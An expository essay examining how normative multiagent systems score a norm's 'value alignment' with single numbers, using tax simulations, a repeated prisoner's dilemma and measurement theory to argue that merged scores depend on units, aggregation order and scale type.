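# Value incommensurability and single-number alignment scores

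## Norms, values and numerical alignment scores

A normative multiagent system is a group of interacting agents, human or software, together with explicit rules, called norms, that govern what they do. The agents might be members of an online community, trading programs in a market, or simulated taxpayers. A norm permits, forbids, taxes or penalises some action, and so changes which states the system reaches. A state is a full description of the system at one moment, including who owns what and who has paid. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, record a stricter definition that participants at a 2007 workshop agreed on, which also requires mechanisms for creating and changing norms and for detecting when an agent breaks them.

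*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses income tax to show what a norm does. Without a tax, the event "salary received" takes a worker to a state in which she has the money she had before plus her full salary. Under a norm that takes 20%, the same event leads to a state in which she has the money she had before plus only 0.8 of her salary. If this norm applies to everybody and a second norm determines how the proceeds are spent, after some years the society has a different distribution of wealth from the one it would otherwise have had. How well the norms serve the values of equality and security depends on whether that distribution is more equal and whether people in it are more secure.

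The study of norms comes out of law, philosophy, sociology and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). When computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, they mostly wanted rules that would keep a team of robots from getting in each other's way. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe the use of norms to promote moral values as a recent departure. Their practical reason for it is that whoever runs a platform often cannot inspect or reprogram the agents that join it, but can still set the rules. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, had already worked on choosing norms by the values they support.

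The idea of a value in this work comes mainly from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory identifies ten basic values, including security and universalism. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and events, and each person orders them by importance. The computer scientists needed the idea of a standard, since a standard for judging events can also be used to judge the states of a simulated world.

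Much of the work on scoring norms in this way comes from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona. Sierra and colleagues presented their formal model at a workshop in 2019, and Montes and Sierra developed it into a method for searching for the norms that score best. The approach is still current. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the value alignment of normative systems among the measures of the VALAWAI project, and VALE 2026's *Call for papers* announces the fourth edition of a workshop series on engineering values into AI.

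### Three steps to a single score

Montes and Sierra simulate a society of 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. The program ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to skip their taxes. Four norms make up the tax code: a tax rate for each wealth group, the share of the common fund that goes back to each group (after the fund has grown by 5%), the probability of catching an evader, and the fine for anyone caught. Each combination of values for these norms is a different tax code.

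The designers care about two values, equality and fairness. Fairness has a narrow meaning here: people who evade their taxes should end up poor.

First, they grade states for each value separately, using a rule called a value function. The function for equality uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. The function for fairness uses the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group.

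Second, they put the grades on one range, from -1 (the state strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (the state strongly promotes it). The equality grade is 1 minus twice the Gini index, and the fairness grade is twice the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1. The grades Montes and Sierra report for the starting state fit these formulas. Its Gini index is about one third, so its equality grade should be about one third, and they report 0.34. The evaders are scattered at random, so about a fifth of them should be in the poorest fifth. That gives a fairness grade near -0.6, and they report -0.59.

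When scores for different values have no common range, changing the units of one can change which option wins. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) imagine a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway that burns much less fuel. They score efficiency by time lost and sustainability by fuel used, both as negative numbers. The city route gets -1.8 for efficiency and -2.0 for sustainability; the highway gets -2.1 and -1.2. The driver regards efficiency as twice as important, so they double the efficiency score and add the sustainability score. The highway wins with -5.4 to the city route's -5.6. If time were recorded in units a tenth as long, the efficiency scores would be -18 for the city route and -21 for the highway. The totals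 would be -38 and -43.2, and the city route would win, although neither the roads nor the driver had changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the merged result depends on the units.

Montes and Sierra chose a bounded range for a related reason. They say that without one, it would be hard to tell which value a set of norms pursues more aggressively. This is a sensible precaution, but giving both grades a range from -1 to 1 does not establish that a tenth of a point of equality is worth a tenth of a point of fairness, just as marking two exams out of 100 does not make them equally hard. The conclusions we can draw from the numbers depend on their scale type, that is, on which renumberings would lose no information.

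Third, they merge the grades using an aggregation function. Sierra and colleagues suggest the plain average as a simple option. Montes and Sierra instead multiply the two grades, keeping the result negative when both grades are negative, so that a state does well only if it does well on both values. A tax code's alignment score is then, roughly, the average merged grade of its final states over many simulated runs.

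A computer can then search for the best tax code. Montes and Sierra searched for the code that did best on equality alone, then on fairness alone, then on the merged score. The three winning codes scored as follows.

| Tax code | Equality | Fairness | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best for the merged score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

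The equality code leaves nearly everybody within a narrow band of wealth, and most of the evaders finish at the top of it, which explains the score of -0.28. A reader who saw only the merged score of -0.26 would not know that the code does extremely well by one standard. If the two scores were averaged instead of multiplied, the code would score about a third, and so would a code that was mediocre on both.

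This problem is not limited to codes that fail badly on one value. In the same study, a fourth tax code scored 0.74 on both equality and fairness. Its merged score was 0.56, the same as that of the fairness code, which scored 0.60 on equality and 0.93 on fairness. This could mean that the two codes are equally good, or only that two quite different mixtures of equality and fairness happened to produce the same product. More generally, it is unclear what anyone can conclude from a merged number when a rule serves one value at the expense of another.

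### Orderings, and what a number adds to them

A value bearer is anything that realises values and can be compared with other things in that respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a career and a beautiful sunset as examples. An institution is also a value bearer. According to an earlier text of the encyclopedia, it may be valuable for the liberty or equality it brings about. A tax code is a value bearer in this way, and equality is one of the values it bears.

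The table's equality column ranks the equality code first, the merged-score code second and the fairness code third. This ranking is complete, meaning that for any two codes, either one is better or they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that if one code is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The equality code's place above the fairness code therefore follows from the other two comparisons. A ranking with both properties is an ordering, also called a weak order because it allows ties. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) defines alignment with a single value as a weak order over the options and uses numbers only to represent that order.

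Ranking the three codes by the fairness column gives the exact reverse of their ranking on equality. In any pair, one code is better on equality and the other on fairness, so each of the three is Pareto-undominated, meaning that no alternative here is at least as good on both values and better on one. The two rankings therefore don't determine which code is best overall.

The merged column, by contrast, ranks all three codes, with the merged-score code first and the equality code last. Numbers can always be ordered, so ranking codes by a single number gives a complete and transitive ordering whether or not the values themselves support one. The ranking also depends on an exchange rate, meaning how much of one value makes up for losing a given amount of the other. The fairness code, for example, has 0.11 less equality than the merged-score code and 0.05 more fairness. Under a weighted sum,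 it ranks higher than the merged-score code only if fairness counts for more than 2.2 times as much as equality. The simulation does not establish how much weight each value should get.

One reply is that there must be some correct rate, even if nobody knows it. That may be right, but some philosophers hold that sometimes neither of two options is better and the two are not equally good, even given full information. A standard example is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If these philosophers are right, completeness fails for overall goodness. Others think this cannot happen, because the grammar of comparison requires that, of any two things, one be at least as good as the other. Some philosophers also doubt transitivity, although Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that one prominent line of attack on it gives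 very little support to their doubts.

The builders of these models know they are assuming that values are commensurable, meaning that they have a common measure. Sierra and colleagues take a consequentialist view, on which the worth of a value shows in the outcomes of the actions that serve it, and they add in a footnote that "consequentialism eventually commits to commensurable values". Sometimes the reason for using numbers is convenience. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, consider letting people rank their values by importance with a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. They grant that people may find this more intuitive, but they use numbers from -1 to 1 in their own example because numbers are easier to compute with.

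### One evaluator or many

A single legislator who cares about both equality and fairness will find the three codes in the tax example hard to rank, even if every citizen shares her outlook. Schwartz regards such conflict as a near-universal part of human life. He says people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, not in a single act. This is harder for a legislator, because a tax code affects equality and fairness at the same time. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) also distinguishes the conflicting values one person can hold from the task of combining the values of a group.

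Disagreement between people is a different problem. You might favour the equality code and your neighbour the fairness code, each with a complete ordering and no doubts about it. The question is then whose ordering should count and for how much. Voting deals with this question, as does social choice theory, the formal study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. People can also disagree about what a value means. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for mutual help whose first users, a community of single mothers, took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than they give. A community supporting older people rejected that meaning because many of its members need help and cannot offer any. It took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

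Sierra and colleagues describe two problems that are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks the same. The first is how to combine one agent's preferences with respect to different values, such as security and privacy, into a single preference. The second is how to combine different agents' preferences with respect to the same value into a preference for the group. Averaging gives an answer to both, over values in the first case and over people in the second. If people combine their values by different methods, the final result can depend on whether values or people are combined first.

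However, unanimity would solve the second problem but not the first. If all 200 agents cared about equality and fairness in the same way, they would have nothing to vote on, but they would still have to decide whether 0.60 and 0.93 is better than 0.71 and 0.88. The first problem, the conflict between values within one evaluator, is the one that bears on whether a merged score means anything, and is the one at issue here.

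A definition can settle in advance whether two options can be incomparable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues aim to learn a separate value system for each agent, but they define a value system as a weak order over the options. Two of their agents may rank the city route and the highway in opposite ways, or one of them may be indifferent, but no agent in the model can leave the two routes unranked.

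## How the degree of alignment is calculated

Researchers often use a function that gives the strength with which a norm promotes a value, but they seldom define it mathematically, according to Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*. They name the model of Sierra and colleagues as an exception. For each value, Serramia and colleagues grade how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is not to, and a norm gets its score from the action it commands, permits or forbids. In the model of Sierra and colleagues, a norm aligns with a value if it moves the world towards states that are preferable with respect to that value.

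### From transitions to a score

Sierra and colleagues represent the world as a labelled transition system, which consists of states, actions and transitions. Each transition specifies which state an action leads to from a given state. A norm changes some of the transitions. Under the 20% income tax, for example, receiving a salary leads to a different state than it would without the tax. Sierra and colleagues call the resulting system a normative world.

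The model represents a value as preferences between states. For each agent and each value, the function Prf(s, s′) gives a number from -1 to 1 for how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to that value. A positive number means the agent prefers s′, a negative number means the agent prefers s, and 0 means the agent prefers neither. The function therefore grades the change from one state to another rather than either state on its own. Because each function belongs to one agent, a norm's alignment always depends on whose preferences are used.

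The preference should depend only on properties of the states that are relevant to the value. Someone who values equality between men and women should look at whether they receive the same pay and parental leave, and should ignore whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Sierra and colleagues leave the general method for turning these properties into a number to future work.

A path is a chain of transitions in which each one starts where the previous one ended. The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over every transition of every path in the normative world:

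alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all transitions of all paths) ÷ (total number of transitions in all paths)

A large world has too many paths to list. Two players with two moves each, for example, can play ten rounds of a game in 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) ways. Sierra and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo sampling: they draw x random paths, each with l transitions, add up the preferences and divide by x times l. To compare two norms, they subtract the second norm's score from the first's and call the result the relative alignment. A positive result means the first norm is better aligned.

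This average gives every transition the same weight, as though all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues say this is unrealistic and that the formula is an initial proposal. One could weight probable paths more heavily, or the distant future more heavily than the next step. One could also consider the variance, since some people prefer steady improvement to large swings.

### Four readings of equality

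The worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, here called Alpha and Beta, choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. A state records how much each player has accumulated.

Sierra and colleagues compare three norms. The first is no tax. The second is an incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The third is a tax of one third of every gain. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors, so mutual cooperation no longer pays better than mutual defection. The players don't get the tax money back under any of the norms.

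The value is equality, and they offer four formulas for it, all from Alpha's side. Let inequality be the gap between the two players divided by the richer player's total, so that it is 0 when they have the same and 1 when one of them has everything. Let Alpha's proportional gain be what she gains in a round divided by her new total. The four formulas are then:

- Strict equality: inequality before the round minus inequality after it.
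- Equality with a condition: 1 minus the inequality after the round, multiplied by Alpha's proportional gain. Sierra and colleagues describe this as preferring more equal states only if one's own gain is not lower.
- Gain with a condition: half of Alpha's proportional gain minus half of Beta's. They describe this as preferring personal gain only if equality is not lower.
- Gain alone: Alpha's proportional gain, whatever happens to equality.

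A single round shows how far these differ. Suppose each player has 6, and then Alpha defects while Beta cooperates. Beta stays at 6. Alpha goes to 15 without a tax, to 12 under the one-third tax and to 10 under the incremental tax. The formulas give:

| Reading | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | -0.60 | -0.50 | -0.40 |
| Equality with a condition | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
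| Gain with a condition | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gain alone | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The incremental tax is the best of the three under strict equality and the worst under both readings that put gain first. It seems right that "gain alone" is not a reading of equality at all, and that selfish players and egalitarians would disagree about taxes. But the two conditional readings have their own problems. "Gain with a condition" is positive in this round although equality has plainly suffered, so the formula does not match its description. It measures how much faster Alpha is growing than Beta. "Equality with a condition" can never be negative in this game, however unequal the round, because no player's total ever falls.

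In the full experiment, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each case, with players choosing at random from the moves open to them. They report the resulting order of the norms but not the scores.

| Reading | Alpha always cooperates, Beta chooses at random | Alpha chooses at random, Beta always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | incremental first, the other two tied | incremental first, the other two tied |
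| Equality with a condition | all tied | incremental first, the other two tied |
| Gain with a condition | all tied | incremental first, the other two tied |
| Gain alone | no tax, then one-third, then incremental | no tax and incremental tied, one-third last |

In the left-hand column, the order of the norms changes with the reading, and the incremental tax drops from first to last under "gain alone". In the right-hand column, Alpha can never come out ahead of Beta, and the first three readings agree. When both players choose at random, all three norms tie under every reading. So calling a norm "aligned with equality" is incomplete without specifying which formula stands for equality, and sometimes also how the people under the norm behave.

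### What happens along a path

Under strict equality, each round contributes the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. When we add up ten rounds, the inequality at every intermediate point is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end, which we then divide by ten.

This explains the first row of the table. Suppose the players start with nothing, and this counts as equality. Alpha always cooperates, and Beta defects in five of the ten rounds. Without a tax, Alpha ends with 30 and Beta with 75, so inequality is 0.6 and the alignment score is -0.060. The one-third tax leaves them with 20 and 50, which is the same ratio and gives the same score. The incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, for an inequality of 0.571 and a score of -0.057. Averaging over all the ways Beta might play gives about -0.059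 and -0.056. The incremental tax therefore scores higher by about 0.003, a tiny difference on a scale 2 units long, though larger than the sampling error of around 0.0001 from 20,000 games. Both scores are negative. Players who start out equal have no inequality to remove, so no norm can score above 0.

The cancellation also means that the score doesn't depend on the intermediate states. Suppose Beta defects on Alpha in the first round and Alpha defects on Beta in the second. The totals go from 0 and 0 to 0 and 9, and then to 9 and 9. The two rounds score -1 and 1, which sum to 0, as do the scores for two rounds of mutual cooperation. The variance, which Sierra and colleagues mention as a possible refinement, would differ between the two games.

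"Gain alone" has no such cancellation. If Alpha goes from 3 to 6 and then from 6 to 9, her proportional gains are 3/6 and 3/9, which add up to 0.83. If she goes from 3 to 9 in one step, her proportional gain is 6/9, or 0.67. Both paths start and end at the same values, but the sum depends on how we split the change into steps. Dividing by the number of steps only reverses the comparison, since the two-step path then averages 0.42 and the one-step path 0.67. It also makes strict equality depend on the number of steps. A fall in inequality from 0.5 to 0 scores 0.5 if recorded as one step and 0.05 if recorded as ten. The steps are obvious in a game with rounds, but in a tax system somebody has to decide whether a step is a month or a year, and scores based on different decisions are not comparable.

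"Gain alone" also depends on where the players start. When Alpha always cooperates, she gains either 6 or 0 in each round without a tax, 4 or 0 under the one-third tax, and 3 or 0 under the incremental tax. Each tax shrinks all her gains by the same factor. If she starts from nothing, this leaves her proportional gains unchanged, so the three norms should tie. The published order, with no tax first and the incremental tax last, makes sense if she starts with something, because going from 1 to 7 is a larger proportional gain than going from 1 to 4. Sierra and colleagues don't state the starting wealth, so readers can't check this explanation.

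In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) keep the same game and averaging formula but change the preferences, partly to make them less sensitive to the particular payoffs. They grade personal gain by rank, so that gains of 0, 3, 6 and 9 score -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. For equality, they grade only the state that a round reaches, with 1 for perfect equality and -1 when one player has everything. In the game where the players take turns to defect, the two rounds now score -1 and 1 and average 0, while steady cooperation averages 1. The score now measures how equal the players were along the way but not how well off they were. Two players who always defect score 1 on equality, as do two players who always cooperate and earn twice as much. In their later tax study, Montes and Sierra graded only the final state of each path.

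All three methods give scores from -1 to 1, but a score of 0 means something different in each. Under strict equality, 0 means that inequality was the same at the end as at the start. Under the 2020 version, it can mean that the players spent the game halfway between equality and its opposite.

### Averaging steps or averaging paths

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the model using Markov decision processes, a standard framework in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Like Sierra and colleagues, Barez and Torr describe their formula as the average change in preference over all transitions. However, their formula averages the steps within each path and then averages those results, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool the steps of all paths and take one average.

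Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single step that scores 0.6 and the other with three steps that each score 0. The pooled formula adds up the four step scores and divides by four, which gives 0.15. The formula of Barez and Torr averages the two path scores, 0.6 and 0, which gives 0.3. The pooled score is lower because it weights every step equally, so the longer path counts for more, whereas Barez and Torr weight every path equally. The two formulas agree when all paths have the same length, as in games of exactly ten rounds, but they can differ when some paths end early, as a car journey does when the car crashes.

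Barez and Torr use the example of a car that can be in one of three states, safe, unsafe or accident, and can drive slowly or fast. One norm is to always drive slowly, and the other is to drive fast when safe. Under the slow norm, the car stays in the safe state, so the preference never changes and alignment with safety is 0. Under the fast norm, the car can go from safe to unsafe, which scores -0.2, and then from unsafe to accident, which scores -0.4. They count four possible paths, without listing them, and report an average of about -0.22, so the slow norm is better aligned with safety.

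The ranking is sensible, but the score measures movement towards or away from safety, not the level of safety. A car that is always safe scores 0, and a car that remains a wreck would also score 0, because in both cases nothing changes.

The probabilities in the example do not affect the result either. Barez and Torr give a 0.8 chance that driving fast takes the car from safe to unsafe and a 0.6 chance that it then leads from unsafe to an accident, but their formula treats all paths as equally likely. If the car always drives fast for two steps, and at each step either moves to a worse state or stays where it is, there are four possible paths. Their average is -0.125 with equal weights but about -0.19 with their actual probabilities, because the path that ends in an accident is the most likely of the four. Equal weights therefore make the fast norm look about a third less bad than it is.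 Barez and Torr, like Sierra and colleagues, say that equal weights are a simplification and suggest adding path probabilities.

Barez and Torr also note that preferences might not be additive, and they list additive preferences among their simplifying assumptions. Both formulas add up the scores of single steps, which makes sense only if the worth of a whole path is the sum of the worth of its parts. The gain from 3 to 9 shows one way this can fail, and there may be others unrelated to the choice of formula. A person might think that two accidents in a week are much more than twice as bad as one, or that a year of redress does not cancel out the year of injustice before it. They add that nobody has tested their formalism on real cases.

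### Merging over values and over people

The calculation so far covers one agent and one value. To score alignment for a whole group and several values, we have to merge preferences across values and across people. Sierra and colleagues draw the possible orders of these two steps as a square. One corner represents every person's preferences with respect to every value, and the opposite corner represents the group's single preference. We can get from one to the other by merging values first or people first.

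Suppose a platform changes its rules, and two members, Ana and Ben, judge the change by security and by privacy.

| | Security | Privacy | Average of the two values | Worse of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | -0.4 | 0.2 | -0.4 |
| Ben | -0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | -0.2 |
| Average of Ana and Ben | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.3 or 0.1 |

With plain averages, both methods give the same result. Ana and Ben each score 0.2, and the average of 0.3 and 0.1 is also 0.2, because both methods average the same four numbers.

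Now suppose that Ana and Ben each judge a change by whichever value it serves worse, and that the group still averages over people. If we merge values first, Ana scores -0.4, Ben scores -0.2, and the group averages -0.3. If we merge people first, the group scores 0.3 for security and 0.1 for privacy, so its overall score is the lower of the two, 0.1. The group therefore opposes the change if we merge values first and mildly favours it if we merge people first, although nobody's opinion has changed. The same happens if Ana and Ben multiply their two scores, as Montes and Sierra do with equality and fairness. Merging values first then gives -0.22, and merging people first gives 0.03.

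The two routes can disagree even when both use averages. Suppose Ana counts security three times as much as privacy, and Ben does the reverse. Ana's overall score is then 0.5 and Ben's is 0.4, so the group's is 0.45. If we average across people first, the group scores 0.3 for security and 0.1 for privacy. No weighted average of those two numbers can exceed 0.3, so no set of group weights makes the two routes agree. It is surely normal for people to weight values differently, since they differ in what they care about most.

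Economists who build welfare indices face the same problem. In *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)*, Alkire and Foster (2010) study a United Nations index that combines income, health and education across a population. They show that the order of averaging over people and over dimensions does not matter if both steps use the same kind of mean, arithmetic or geometric, a property known as path independence. One of their indices takes the arithmetic mean over people and the geometric mean over the three dimensions, so the order matters. They average over people first because the individual data needed for the other order are not available. Using the same kind of mean in both steps carries over only partly to alignment scores, because a geometric mean requires non-negative numbers and alignment scores run from -1 to 1.

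There is sometimes a reason to want the order to matter. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a measure by Seth that merges each person's dimensions first and then merges people with a different kind of mean, which makes it sensitive to whether the same people do badly on everything. If Ana and Ben swapped privacy scores, Ana would have 0.8 for security and 0.6 for privacy, and Ben would have -0.2 and -0.4. The averages for security and privacy would still be 0.3 and 0.1, so merging people first would give the same result, even though Ana would now gain on both values and Ben would lose on both. Merging values first with the worse-value rule would raise the group's score from -0.3 to 0.1. This doesn't settle whether the score should rise when all the losses fall on Ben, and a different rule could lower it.

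Merging people first can also give a group inconsistent opinions. Suppose the platform asks Ana and Ben for their scores on security, on privacy and overall, and averages each answer separately. The group's scores are then 0.3, 0.1 and -0.3. Ana and Ben both hold that the overall score is the lower of the other two, which would make the group's overall score 0.1. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, for all but simple problems, no rule for merging people's judgements on connected issues can meet six attractive conditions at once, including treating all individuals alike and deciding each issue only from what people think about that issue.

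General requirements on the merging rule do not determine which rule to use. Osman and d'Inverno need a rule for a related purpose, merging the importance of several specific values into that of a broader one. They require that the result not depend on the order of the inputs, equal the common figure when all inputs are the same, and never fall when an input rises. Any such rule gives a result between the lowest and highest inputs, and they leave the exact choice to whoever builds the system. The plain average and the worse-value rule both meet these requirements, but the first puts Ana and Ben's group at 0.2 and the second puts it at -0.3.

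Sierra and colleagues do not commit to any particular aggregation function either. They leave open how to find the best function for merging a group's preferences, and they express the best one as the function that gives the highest alignment score. Taken literally, this would be a poor test. Among rules that stay between the group's lowest and highest opinions, the one that always takes the highest gives the largest score at every transition, so it would always be chosen. A norm would then count as aligned with the group's values whenever, at each step, at least one member was pleased.

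## Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Most of the formulas so far average grades. An average is informative about a norm only if equal differences between grades correspond to equal differences in how well the states serve the value. Whether they do depends on the scale type.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, introduced the scale types that statistics textbooks later adopted. A committee of British scientists had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to that of its stimulus was meaningless without an explanation of what adding two sensations means. Stevens, a psychologist who had helped devise a scale of loudness, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and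 classified scales by their admissible transformations, the renumberings that preserve all the recorded information.

| Scale type | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | Multiply by a positive number, then add any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
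| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive number | Length, weight |

Stevens also included a nominal scale, on which numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts.

The more information a scale records, the fewer ways we can change its numbers without losing some of it. Squaring the hardness numbers of minerals leaves the minerals in the same order, and order is all that the hardness scale records. Squaring a list of lengths would make a plank twice as long as another come out four times as long. Stevens turned this into a practical test. If a scale remains as useful after we add a constant to every number, it is not a ratio scale. If it remains as useful after we square or cube the numbers, it is not even an interval scale.

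Stevens counted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* from 1971 onwards, is stricter. Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that anyone who proposes a measure has to solve two problems. The existence problem is to show that observed relations between the objects have the same structure as relations between numbers. The uniqueness problem is to find which other numbers would represent those relations equally well, and its solution gives the scale type. For example, we can see which of two rods is longer by putting them side by side, and we can combine them by laying them end to end. These observations obey laws that match those of "greater than" and "plus", and from the laws one can prove that length has a ratio scale. So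 on this theory, a researcher cannot simply declare that a set of scores forms an interval scale.

The same idea gives a test for single statements. According to *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, a numerical statement is meaningful only if admissible transformations do not change its truth. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation. In Celsius, "20 degrees is twice as hot as 10" fails the test because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces this kind of mistake to the zero of the Celsius scale, which is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. "The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30" is meaningful, because in Fahrenheit the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, and both rises are 18 degrees.

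"Meaningless" is a technical term here. The sentence about 20 degrees is meaningless because its truth depends on which of two equally good thermometers we read, even though everybody understands it.

### Why an average needs an interval scale

Suppose we can grade a state's equality only as low, middle or high. We simulate each of two norms twice. Norm A leads to a middle state both times, and norm B leads to a low state once and a high state once. To average the grades, we have to turn them into numbers.

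| Numbers for low, middle, high | Average for norm A | Average for norm B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | Norm B |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Norm A |

All three codings put the grades in the right order, so if order is all we know, none is better than the others. "Norm B has the higher average" is true under one coding and false under the other two, so it is not meaningful. Coding the grades as 1, 2, 3 assumes that the two steps between them are equal, so it is no more neutral than the other codings.

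Norm A has the higher average exactly when the step from low to middle is larger than the step from middle to high. An ordinal scale does not record which step is larger. But this case does not require a full interval scale, because a legislator who was sure that the first step is larger could choose norm A without knowing how much larger.

An interval scale avoids this problem, because we can rescale the grades only by multiplying them all by a positive number a and adding b. This changes every average in the same way, so the averages stay in the same order. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* recounts an example by Roberts in which the ratings are only ordinal. Two groups have ratings from 1 to 5, and Roberts rescores the five ratings as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The ratings keep their order, but the group that had the lower average now has the higher one, 101 to 100. Comparing medians would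 have been safe, because the middle rating stays in the middle under any rescoring that preserves order.

A comparison of averages holds under every increasing recoding when one norm reaches each grade, or a better one, at least as often as the other. For example, a norm that led to one middle and one high state would have a higher average than norm A under any such coding. Norms A and B don't meet this condition, because A always reaches at least the middle grade and B does so only half the time, but only B ever reaches the high grade.

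### Equal steps on a scale from -1 to 1

An alignment score for a single value may record no more than the labels "low, middle, high" do, although it looks much more precise. Suppose four states, P, Q, R and S, have grades of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 on equality, so that the moves from P to Q and from R to S are both worth 0.2. Cubing the grades keeps the scale between -1 and 1, its zero at 0 and the states in the same order. But the move from P to Q is now worth 0.026 and the move from R to S is worth 0.386, about 15 times as much. If the original grades record only order, the cubed grades are just as good. Treating the original steps as equal therefore requires evidence beyond the order of the states.

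Judgements about differences are one source of evidence. We could ask a legislator whether the improvement from P to Q is as large as the improvement from R to S. One answer is not enough, because her answers have to fit together. *Theory of Measurement* (Luce and Suppes 1974) gives a condition that any such set of judgements must satisfy. Here it implies that if the step from P to Q equals the step from R to S, then the step from P to R must equal the step from Q to S. If she accepts the first equality and rejects the second, no grades can represent her judgements as differences. If her answers satisfy this and the other conditions over a rich enough set of states, the grades form an interval scale.

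We could also ask her to choose between uncertain prospects. One norm leads to Q or R with equal chances, and another leads to P or S with equal chances. Both average 0.5, so an alignment score that averages over simulated runs rates them equally. If she also judges them equally good, this supports the claim that the steps are equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices like these determine an interval scale of utility if they satisfy certain axioms. But a cautious legislator might judge the two steps equal and still choose the first norm because it rules out the worst state. The grades would then be fine, but averaging them would be a mistake. Luce and Suppes report that people's choices violate one of the main axioms, although few dispute it as a principle of rational choice.

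The evidence we need also depends on where the grades come from. Some are based on a physical or economic quantity. In the tax simulation, the equality grade was 1 minus twice the Gini index, so P, Q, R and S have Gini indices of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The Gini index is half the average wealth gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by average wealth. The moves from P to Q and from R to S therefore each narrow the average gap by a fifth of average wealth. Because we can calculate this, no legislator has to judge whether the two steps are equal.

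However, this shows only that the steps are equal in the quantity, not that they are equal in value. Research on hearing met the same problem. We can measure the physical intensity of a sound very well, but Luce and Suppes point out that it corresponds poorly to people's judgements of, for example, when one tone is half as loud as another. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner concluded that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If he was right, equal steps in intensity are unequal steps in loudness. Similarly, someone could think that reducing extreme inequality matters much more than removing the last traces of it.

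Suppose she grades equality as 1 minus twice the square of the Gini index. This function also runs from -1 to 1 and ranks all states in the same order as the original. But the move from P to Q is now worth 0.16 and the move from R to S only 0.04. Changing the function in this way can change which norm is better. Suppose one tax code always ends with a Gini index of 0.25, and another ends with 0.05 in half the runs and 0.40 in the other half.

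| Equality grade | Steady code | Variable code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus twice the Gini index | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 minus twice its square | 0.875 | 0.8375 |

The variable code ranks higher under the first grade and the steady code ranks higher under the second, although both grades use the same measurements and put states in the same order from least to most equal. I think the first grade is more natural for reporting how unequal a society is.

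 Better data on wealth would not decide between them, though, because they disagree only about how much each change matters.

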